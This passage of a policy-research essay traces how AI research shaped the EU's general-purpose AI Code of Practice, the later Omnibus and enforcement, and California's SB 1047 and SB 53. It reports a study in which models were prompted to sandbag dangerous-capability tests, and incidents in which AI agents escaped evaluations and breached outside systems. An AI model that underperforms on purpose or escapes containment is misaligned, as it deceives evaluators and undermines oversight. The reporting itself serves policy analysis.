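The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Participants argued most about copyright and which systemic risks companies would have to assess. The first draft listed six such risks. The second put some, including nuclear risks and loss of oversight, on a main list, and moved others, including threats to fundamental rights, to a list of "additional risks for consideration". Critics replied that this made assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination optional, contrary to the Act's definition of systemic risk. In the third draft the experts kept both lists and gave the second list a longer name, and critics accused them of putting corporate interests above human rights.

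In July the experts dropped the two tiers. Signatories now have to analyse whether other risks, such as those to mental health, are systemic too. The experts also dropped protection for whistleblowers but kept a requirement for outside evaluation of the most advanced models.

Each round, unlike the trilogue, gave researchers a published text and a few weeks to criticise it. The exception was the period between March and July 2025. Experts in the working groups reported a distinct lack of transparency from the Commission, starting around the third draft, and Torchio and Goodger think many of the concessions to industry date from those last months. US officials were also pressing the Commission at the time. Torchio and Goodger had help with their brief from the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for strict rules, but they still call the result an acceptable compromise.

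*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups whose governments had opposed binding rules in 2023, also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

### Measures with a research trail

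Nobody has published a record of which paper led to which measure, so any link has to be inferred from dates, wording and the people involved. Two measures in the safety chapter could plausibly have come from papers published after the deal.

The better case concerns outsiders who test models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2024, argued that researchers were avoiding useful tests because companies could sue them or close their accounts. It asked companies to promise not to do either to people who tested in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly. Signatories of the Code promise no legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who meet similar conditions. The paper may have influenced this commitment, because the pairing of legal with technical protection is distinctive and Bommasani, a co-author, was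 a vice-chair of the Code, though in the group on transparency. The drafters could also have borrowed the idea from computer security, where researchers had won similar promises from software companies years earlier.

The second measure deals with sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. In June 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that they could prompt GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring normally on harmless ones. The Code requires companies to use testing methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, and gives sandbagging as the example. Researchers had worried about deceptive models well before 2024, so the paper's contribution was probably to demonstrate the problem, five months before the Code's first draft.

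Commitment 8, by contrast, requires a company to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This looks a lot like the "three lines" model used by banks and other firms, in which one group takes risks, another monitors them and a third audits both. Jonas Schuett proposed applying that model to AI companies in December 2022, a year before the deal. The measure therefore owes more to established practice and Schuett's paper than to anything published after the Act's text was settled.

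Research has continued to inform this commitment since publication. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the wording of Commitment 8, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist for companies. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In 2023 a paper on either subject would have been too detailed for anybody negotiating the Act, but by 2026 the regulator was asking for such work.

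### Have the critics of compute thresholds changed anything?

In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (May 2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, but they would use other evidence to decide what a company then has to do.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). Like Kutterer, she thought the link between compute and risk was uncertain and expected a fixed number to go out of date. She added that developers can improve a model after its main training run or by letting it compute for longer when it answers. If governments want thresholds anyway, she recommended adjusting the figure as the models on the market change and combining it with other measures of risk.

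The European Commission's online edition of *Article 51* still gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, although the article requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article names two reasons for doing so, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and they can justify opposite changes. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach a given capability, a model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would need about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware also lets a growing number of ordinary models exceed 10^25, and since the Act reserves its top tier for models that match the most advanced ones, that is a reason to raise it. A researcher who wants a delegated act has to say which reason should take priority, and neither 2024 paper settles that question.

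The Commission adopted its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for those models began to apply (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The guidelines added compute thresholds and removed none. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

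The guidelines make some concessions to the critics, but these are hard to credit to either paper. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, and a model above 10^23 that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count as general-purpose. Others were asking for much the same. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supported compute as an "imperfect" proxy "for now" and asked for an alternative based on capabilities. The guidelines also tell companies what to include in the total, such as compute spent on generating synthetic training data. Hooker had complained that it was unclear how to count compute over a model's whole life, but any company that had to report the figure would have had the same complaint.

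Hooker proposes combining several measures, and Annex XIII of the Act takes a similar approach. It lists criteria the Commission can use to designate a model as a systemic risk even if the model falls below the threshold. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the criteria include the kinds of input and output a model handles and its results on benchmarks. The negotiators had agreed on that approach in 2023, before either paper appeared. Heim and Koessler's view is also close to official policy, because the Act already treated compute as a presumption that a company could try to rebut. The official texts would probably read much the same if neither paper existed. The papers' best chance of influencing policy is still ahead, because the Commission can amend the threshold at any time.

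### The Digital Omnibus

While researchers were looking for ways to influence the Act's details, the Commission proposed changing its articles. The proposal came on 19 November 2025, fifteen months after the Act entered into force, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The AI amendments would mainly postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

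Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* gives the official reasons for reopening the Act. Small firms, start-ups and industry groups had complained that some duties were too complex for the risk involved and overlapped with other laws. Member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and there were no harmonised standards to follow. The lack of standards complicates the view that standard-setting is a quiet, technical way for experts to contribute, because the delay in producing them helped to reopen the law.

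Negotiators then nearly missed the date that made the change urgent. In spring 2026, what was meant to be the last trilogue collapsed over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted such products regulated under their own sectors' laws instead of the AI Act, but the centre-left and several member states refused. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz had pushed for the switch to sector laws, calling EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. The day before the talks, his Social Democratic coalition partners wrote to their MEPs, urging them to oppose it.

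The two sides reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied.

| Subject | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
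| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Competitiveness politics explains the Omnibus much better than research does. The Commission presented it as a way to cut costs for companies, the main dispute was over German industry's products, and no study seems to have featured prominently on either side. Researchers also had little view into the process. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum through which academics, civil society and companies can advise on implementation, but seven months after applications closed the Commission hadn't set it up. In a joint appeal, 35 organisations and researchers complained that debate on the Omnibus had taken place in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry. The complaint about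 missing standards was justified, though. Companies cannot easily build compliance systems around standards that don't exist, and even a legislator with no interest in competitiveness might have granted more time.

As in Colorado, the long gap between enactment and application gave opponents of the law a date to organise around, and it gave other campaigners an opening. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexual images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Omnibus was already before Parliament and the Council, and they used it to ban systems that make such images. This is close to what Howlett called a spillover window. The annual review of banned practices was designed for additions of this kind, but the scandal and the pending bill led to this one sooner.

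The Omnibus also created new dates for researchers. Under a new paragraph reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, AI in some regulated products may be exempt from particular duties where the law for that sector protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027, so a careful comparison of medical device law with the AI Act would be useful mainly before that date. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is also taking comments until 15 January 2027 on its template for assessing how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights.

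### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes, take a model off the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A few days earlier, researchers and civil society groups had written to the Commission's leaders asking them to use these powers early. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, as saying that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the request on record before the Commission made its first decisions.

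The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then.

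Researchers now have an official place in this work through the Scientific Panel. The panel's main formal power is the qualified alert, a warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. Its 60 members, named in Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*, include Anderljung, Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who all helped write the Code. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is both a member and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The office employs more than 125 people, about half as many as the British AI Security Institute.

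The Panel's first visible contribution was a list of questions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations. The Panel met Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Panel then supplied questions for requests to both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question came from research, and it was in a regulator's letter within months, without a delegated act or a formal alert.

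The Act may not cover these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that legal experts doubt it applies here. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

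Torchio and Goodger had pointed to a closely related gap in September 2025. They criticised the Code for having no measures against systemic risk from models still inside the company, and for requiring full reports to regulators only when a model is released. Their brief came out ten weeks after the Code, too late to influence its text. Since the incidents, it has become an obvious starting point for the review due by 2027.

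Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources said the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

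## How did the 2024 calendar shape the fight over California's SB 1047?

California's legislators had until the end of August 2024 to pass SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom then had a month to sign or veto it. He vetoed it on 29 September. When EU legislators adopted the AI Act, they left years of detail for other bodies to settle, but California had no such law after the veto, so researchers whose findings came out that autumn had no code or guidelines to contribute to.

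### A calendar known since 2022

The California legislature works in two-year sessions. A bill introduced in the first year can carry over into the second if the chamber where it began passes it by the end of January. A bill introduced in the second year must pass both chambers by the end of August, or its sponsor has to start again in the next session. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, in the second year of a session.

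The California State Assembly's *2024 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2022) lists the deadlines that SB 1047 had to meet. The clerks had set them by 1 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last ordinary committee deadline for amending a bill, 16 August 2024, was public 21 months ahead.

A California bill goes first to policy committees, which deal with its subject, and then, if it costs the state money, to an appropriations committee. If the full chamber passes it, the bill goes through the same steps in the other chamber. The appropriations committees put expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decide on them together just before the deadline. Some bills die there and others come out with amendments. Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about the Last Part of the Legislative Session*, calls the votes on these files the main focus once the policy committees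 have finished most of their work. The final deadline is less flexible than the others. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* explains that the state constitution bars nearly all bills from passing after 1 September of an even-numbered year, so legislators treat midnight on 31 August as the cutoff.

The committee votes and the first Senate vote in the table come from LegiScan's *Votes*, a record of the bill's roll calls.

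| Deadline in 2024 | What had to happen | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Introduction | 7 February |
| 26 April | Policy committees in the first chamber | Judiciary 2 April (9–0), Governmental Organization 23 April (11–0) |
| 17 May | Appropriations in the first chamber | On the suspense file 6 May, off it 16 May (5–0) |
| 24 May | Vote of the first chamber | Senate, 21 May (32–1) |
| 3 July | Policy committees in the second chamber | Privacy 18 June (8–0), Judiciary 2 July (9–1) |
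| 16 August | Appropriations in the second chamber | 15 August, with large amendments |
| 23 August | Last amendments on the floor | Text closed |
| 31 August | Final votes | Assembly 28 August (48–16), Senate 29 August (30–9) |
| 30 September | Governor's decision | Veto, 29 September |

The official count of the Assembly vote is 48 to 16, which the European Audiovisual Observatory also gives. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported 41 to 9. This was probably an early count, since 41 is a bare majority of the Assembly's 80 members and members can add their votes after the first tally.

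Four of the decisions came one day before the deadline. Legislators had also set aside little time for reflection near the end. On 26 August, 901 bills were still waiting for a vote (Gillmore, 2024, *Last Week of California’s Legislative Session Brings Busy Schedules, Tight Deadlines*), or about 150 for each remaining day. A team that began a study on the day Wiener introduced the bill had 191 days to finish it and explain it to staff before the August committee deadline.

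### What the bill required, and who changed it

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its April hearing (2024) describes an early version that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order, and any model likely to perform as well as those on common benchmarks.

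Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability". A model had one if it could help somebody cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, help somebody cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or do damage on that scale by acting on its own. A developer that could not rule these out had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that named the tests it would run. The developer could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

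Developers would submit their certificates, signed under penalty of perjury, to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. Cloud companies would have to check who was buying enough computing power to train such a model. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

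The benchmark test was the first part of the bill to be removed. The Senate committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could tell what the test meant in practice. By June the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The cost test let supporters answer the charge that the bill would burden start-ups.

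The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) rewrote much of the bill for its hearing on 18 June, and its analysis gives a reason for each change. The bill had exempted models that a developer judged safe in advance. The Chamber's coalition called this a catch-22, since a developer cannot find out what a model can do before training it. The committee agreed, but it responded by removing the exemption. This made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model then had to write a protocol and assess the model's risks.

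The committee was more accommodating on shutdowns. Programmers who work on open models, which anyone can download and modify, feared that developers would have to build in a way to shut down every copy. The amended bill required this only for copies the developer controlled.

The Future of Life Institute had asked in the spring for mandatory outside audits, and the Senate committee had passed the idea on to Wiener. The June text required audits starting in 2028 and let the Frontier Model Division change the compute thresholds starting in 2027. Because the division now had more power, the committee placed it under a five-member board with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community.

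The largest changes to the bill came in August, and their best-documented source is a letter from Anthropic. On 23 July, during the summer recess, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, arguing that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. The company had spent several months drafting its own safety policy and found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. It therefore wanted the state to let each company decide what its safety protocol contained, to punish dishonesty about the protocol, and to hold a company responsible if a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed.

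On 21 August, after the committee had acted, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposed version. Anthropic's two letters, read with reports on the final text, show which of its requested changes were made.

| Request in July | Outcome in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though some powers went to the state's Government Operations Agency |
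| Limit enforcement before any harm has happened | Partly; the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill |
| Let the quality of a protocol count in deciding liability | Yes |
| Remove the penalty for perjury | Yes |
| Treat a modified model as new only above $10 million of fine-tuning, or 10 percent of the original cost if greater | A $10 million threshold |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | No |
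| Drop the identity checks by cloud companies | No |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Not enough to satisfy Anthropic |

Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Others wanted the amendments too, and an appropriations committee has its own reasons to cut a new state agency. But Anthropic's letter reached the person who could change the text three weeks before the last day for changing it in committee, and it offered replacements that were already worked out. Few researchers with a view on SB 1047 probably did all of this.

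The final bill still required developers to be able to turn off models they controlled. It also required them to submit their safety plans to the attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm or an imminent threat to public safety, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Anthropic now thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain.

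### What legislators could know by August

Legislators' evidence on catastrophic risk was mostly expert judgement. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the 2023 pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction, and endorsements of the bill by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It also quoted a March 2024 report in which the Center for New American Security, a think tank, argued that governments would almost certainly act too late if they waited for concrete harm. The Assembly committee's analysis opened with an early June letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public.

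These documents are good evidence that well-informed people were worried, but they do not show how likely a catastrophe was or which models might cause one. Wiener argued more specifically that a model's average performance rises predictably with training computation, though performance on any single task is harder to predict. He added that tests of existing models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Anthropic wrote in a letter that its work with specialists in biological and cyber threats pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. That was potentially the most useful evidence in the debate, but the letter contained no results that legislative staff could check.

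The threshold of 10^26 operations had even less support, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged. The committee thought that GPT-4 was unlikely to cause a critical harm, that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. It relied on a blog post by an investment firm for its statement that the leading models had used about a tenth of the threshold.

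Fine-tuning, or giving a finished model extra training, exposed a bigger gap. Under the June text, responsibility for a covered model passed to whoever fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for the original training. The committee compared this threshold with the amount of fine-tuning people needed in practice. OpenAI told its customers that 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, GPT-4's original training text was 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as much.

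A change in behaviour is far from a dangerous capability, so the comparison does not show where the threshold should be, though it suggests that a developer could be responsible for modifications far larger than any it could foresee. The committee kept the figure anyway and left the division to correct it when evidence became available. Anthropic's $10 million figure was not based on a study of risk either. The company argued that fine-tuning on that scale was rare, so the rule would apply only to businesses that could afford to comply.

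Research on open models was the most extensive, but it was inconclusive. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the US House science committee, relied on it in a 7 August letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the effects of open models to support her claim that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or dangerous weapons from advanced models. She also cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being.

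The agency's report is a rare case of research that arrived in time for SB 1047, since it came out during the recess, before the last committee stage. Lofgren drew a slightly stronger conclusion from the Kapoor paper than it supported. Kapoor and colleagues had found that existing research was insufficient to measure how much risk open models add to what people can already do with other tools, and a supporter of the bill could have cited the same finding as a reason for caution.

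Lofgren's stronger point was that SB 1047 would have made developers assess whether a model could cause a critical harm, although no standardised evaluation could settle this with confidence. She also warned that companies might leave California or withhold models from it, but her only evidence was Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe.

Some of these questions could have been studied quickly. A team could probably have measured within six months how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the safeguards from a smaller model. But nobody could have tested the models that SB 1047 would cover, because as far as legislators knew, none existed. At most, researchers could have shown how the specific abilities that the bill was about changed across successive smaller models. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds and Hooker's criticism of them were both out by the end of July,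 but drafters could not learn from either whether danger begins at 10^26 operations or somewhere else.

### What the veto message says

The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*, and for the next three weeks the decision was his alone. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) began by saying that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then objected to a threshold based on cost and computation for two reasons. It would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public a "false sense of security". It would also impose strict duties on a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

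By this argument, the bill was both too narrow and too broad. Both objections were almost six months old. In April the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had called the definition of a covered model "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", for much the same reasons. The two objections call for different remedies. If small models are dangerous, the state should regulate more developers, but if the danger depends on use, it should regulate the businesses that use models, as the EU's AI Act mostly does, and give the developers of general models lighter duties.

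Newsom also wrote that regulation has to keep pace with the technology. Legislators had tried to provide for that in the June text by letting the Frontier Model Division revise the thresholds every year. The August amendments abolished the division but moved some of its powers to another agency. Newsom did not mention either arrangement.

Later in the message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but made his best-known demand by refusing to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define this term, which is not a standard one. It most naturally means a study of how the abilities of AI systems have changed over time, with a projection of where they are going. On that reading, his demand was sensible, and it was for roughly what the two committees had lacked. They had trends in computing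 power and average performance, but none in the ability of AI systems to help make a weapon or attack a power grid.

Newsom pointed to ongoing work in place of the missing analysis. The US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks, and state agencies were studying threats to California's infrastructure under an order he issued in September 2023. He cited no published study for or against the bill.

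### Did the missing evidence decide the matter?

On one reading, Newsom meant what he said. The gaps were real, and the bill's own supporters had recorded several of them. He also explicitly rejected two easier excuses, that there was no problem to solve and that a state had no business acting on national security. He promised to work on the subject with experts, when he could have satisfied the industry by leaving it to Washington. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he had turned to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, among others. The following year the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) also presented the veto as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks useless rules and waiting risks acting too late. But the committee was then considering another bill by Wiener that would need Newsom's signature,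 so it had good reason to be polite about his explanation.

On the other reading, Newsom vetoed the bill under pressure, and the lack of evidence gave him a respectable reason. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thinks heavy lobbying and political calculation explain the veto, and does not believe that Newsom found the bill insufficiently comprehensive. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as Axios reported, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. None of the opponents asked for rules that also covered small models.

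Newsom also faced pressure from his own party. According to Ballotpedia's *2024 California legislative session*, Democrats held 32 of 40 Senate seats and 62 of 80 in the Assembly, enough to pass the bill without Republican votes. Only one senator voted against it in May, but nine did in August, although the August version was milder. Lofgren admitted in her letter that she had not expected the bill to move so quickly. On 15 August, while the Assembly was still amending the text, she and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom. The signatories, listed in another letter from House Science Committee Democrats, included Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna when it urged a veto.

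The wording suggests that the two readings partly overlap. Lofgren wrote that she supported governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words to describe the work of the US AI Safety Institute. His staff may have drawn on her letter, or she and Newsom may both have picked up a phrase then in circulation. If his staff did draw on her letter, the argument about evidence reached the governor through a politician whose opposition also mattered to him for other reasons, and even Newsom would find it hard to separate the two influences.

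Pressure probably explains the veto better than the evidence does. Nobody could have supplied a trajectory analysis between 9 and 30 September. Lofgren's proposal to put the bill aside for further study would have had the same effect as a vote against it, as any request for more evidence does in August of the second year of a California session, because the session is about to end. A good study in July of how dangerous capabilities grow with scale would have removed Newsom's most quotable reason for the veto, but not his objection that the bill ignored how people use AI, which is a view about what the state should regulate. He could still have vetoed the bill, though his letter would have been less persuasive.

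Wiener had no realistic way to override the veto. The legislature had begun its final recess at the end of August, and an override requires two-thirds of each chamber. That meant 54 votes in the Assembly, where 48 members had supported the bill. The next session opened on 2 December 2024, and anyone who wanted a California law on frontier models had to start again with a new bill.

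## Did the report written after the veto shape the next California law?

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three experts to supply some of the research he had said was missing, in a report on how California should govern the most advanced AI models. Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, went through the legislature while they worked, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener's drafters copied several sentences of the report almost word for word, so they clearly used it. It is harder to say whether California would have passed much the same law without it.

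### Who wrote the report, and how

The three leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The lead writers were Scott Singer of Carnegie and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who was then also helping to write the EU's Code of Practice.

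The Working Group published a draft on 18 March 2025, a week before SB 53 had its first Senate hearing. Two dozen reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, read the draft, and members of the public sent comments. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June. By then the Senate had passed SB 53, but the Assembly's committees had not yet amended it. The report neither supports nor opposes any bill.

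They also ran no experiments. Their account of the state of the technology relied on the International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 review by 96 experts led by Bengio. They argued that the science of testing AI was too immature to support policy alone, so they counted historical comparisons, modelling and simulations as evidence too.

Most of the report's historical cases concern warnings that governments or companies ignored. In 1988 a student's self-copying program compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all machines on the internet within a day, but the weaknesses it exposed remained afterward because designers had built them into the network. From this case the report concluded that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely." Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and paid for studies that cast doubt on the harm. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast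 global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

These comparisons show that early rules can matter for decades and that companies sometimes hide what they know. They are poor evidence on whether a government should act early, because the report's main cases are ones where governments should have done so. Its shorter examples of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts are all successes. To measure the harm of acting too soon, a historian would also have to look for rules that governments adopted early and later regretted.

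Newsom had asked in his veto message for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom taps the nation’s top experts for groundbreaking AI report* (2025) described the group's work in almost the same words. The report's closest equivalent to such an analysis is a short section on what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google thought that one of its next models might give significant help with serious cyberattacks. According to the report, evidence on weapons and on loss of control had grown even in the three months since the draft.

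That evidence, much of it from the companies' own documents, is useful for showing that abilities were rising, but it isn't a projection. The report said that experts disagreed over whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with some evidence for each view. Newsom therefore signed SB 53 without the analysis he had asked for, at least on the most natural reading of his words.

Most of the report's recommendations were ways to produce better evidence. Developers should publish more about their safety practices, pre-release testing, data sources and how people use their models. The state should protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents. Outsiders should be able to test models without fear of legal trouble, and legislators should be able to revise the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers. The report called this approach "trust but verify".

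### What was in the bill before and after

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, nearly three weeks before the final report. At that point the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and set out plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, both of which Wiener had carried over from SB 1047. The Assembly later added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), so the Senate's May vote is not evidence that senators supported them.

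Wiener added them on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill at its hearing on 16 July, but amendments of 5 September weakened it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen ways these later changes had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

| Subject | Working Group, June 2025 | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 in September |
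|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish safety practices and the results of testing before release | Detailed safety protocol, and a full report on each new model | A more general framework, and summaries of risk assessments |
| Models in internal use | Oversight of internal testing as well as released products | Developers publish their risk assessments | Developers send confidential summaries to the state |
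| Incident reports | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same deadlines, but fewer kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of risk as well as of illegal acts | Employees, contractors and outside assessors | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Companies covered | Adaptable thresholds, and caution about tests of company size | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Basic duties above 10^26 operations, full duties above $500 million in revenue |
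| Outside assessment | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits; companies describe how they use outside assessors |

The clearest sign that the drafters used the report is in the legislative findings at the start of the July text, five of which repeat the Working Group's numbered principles nearly word for word. One principle lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The drafters kept that sentence but cut third-party evaluations, and they removed the reference to "trust but verify" from another principle. The bill had no audit provisions at the time, so they may only have been matching the findings to its contents.

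Findings impose no duties, but one of the July amendments did, and it can be traced to particular passages of the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report's extracts from Google's and OpenAI's safety documents, in which both companies judged their models against capability thresholds, or levels of ability that call for extra precautions. The committee noticed that SB 53 covered developers' tests but not these thresholds, and Wiener agreed to add them. The final text still requires large developers to describe their thresholds, but it no longer requires them to tell the state when a model first crosses one.

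### Where the final law departed from the report

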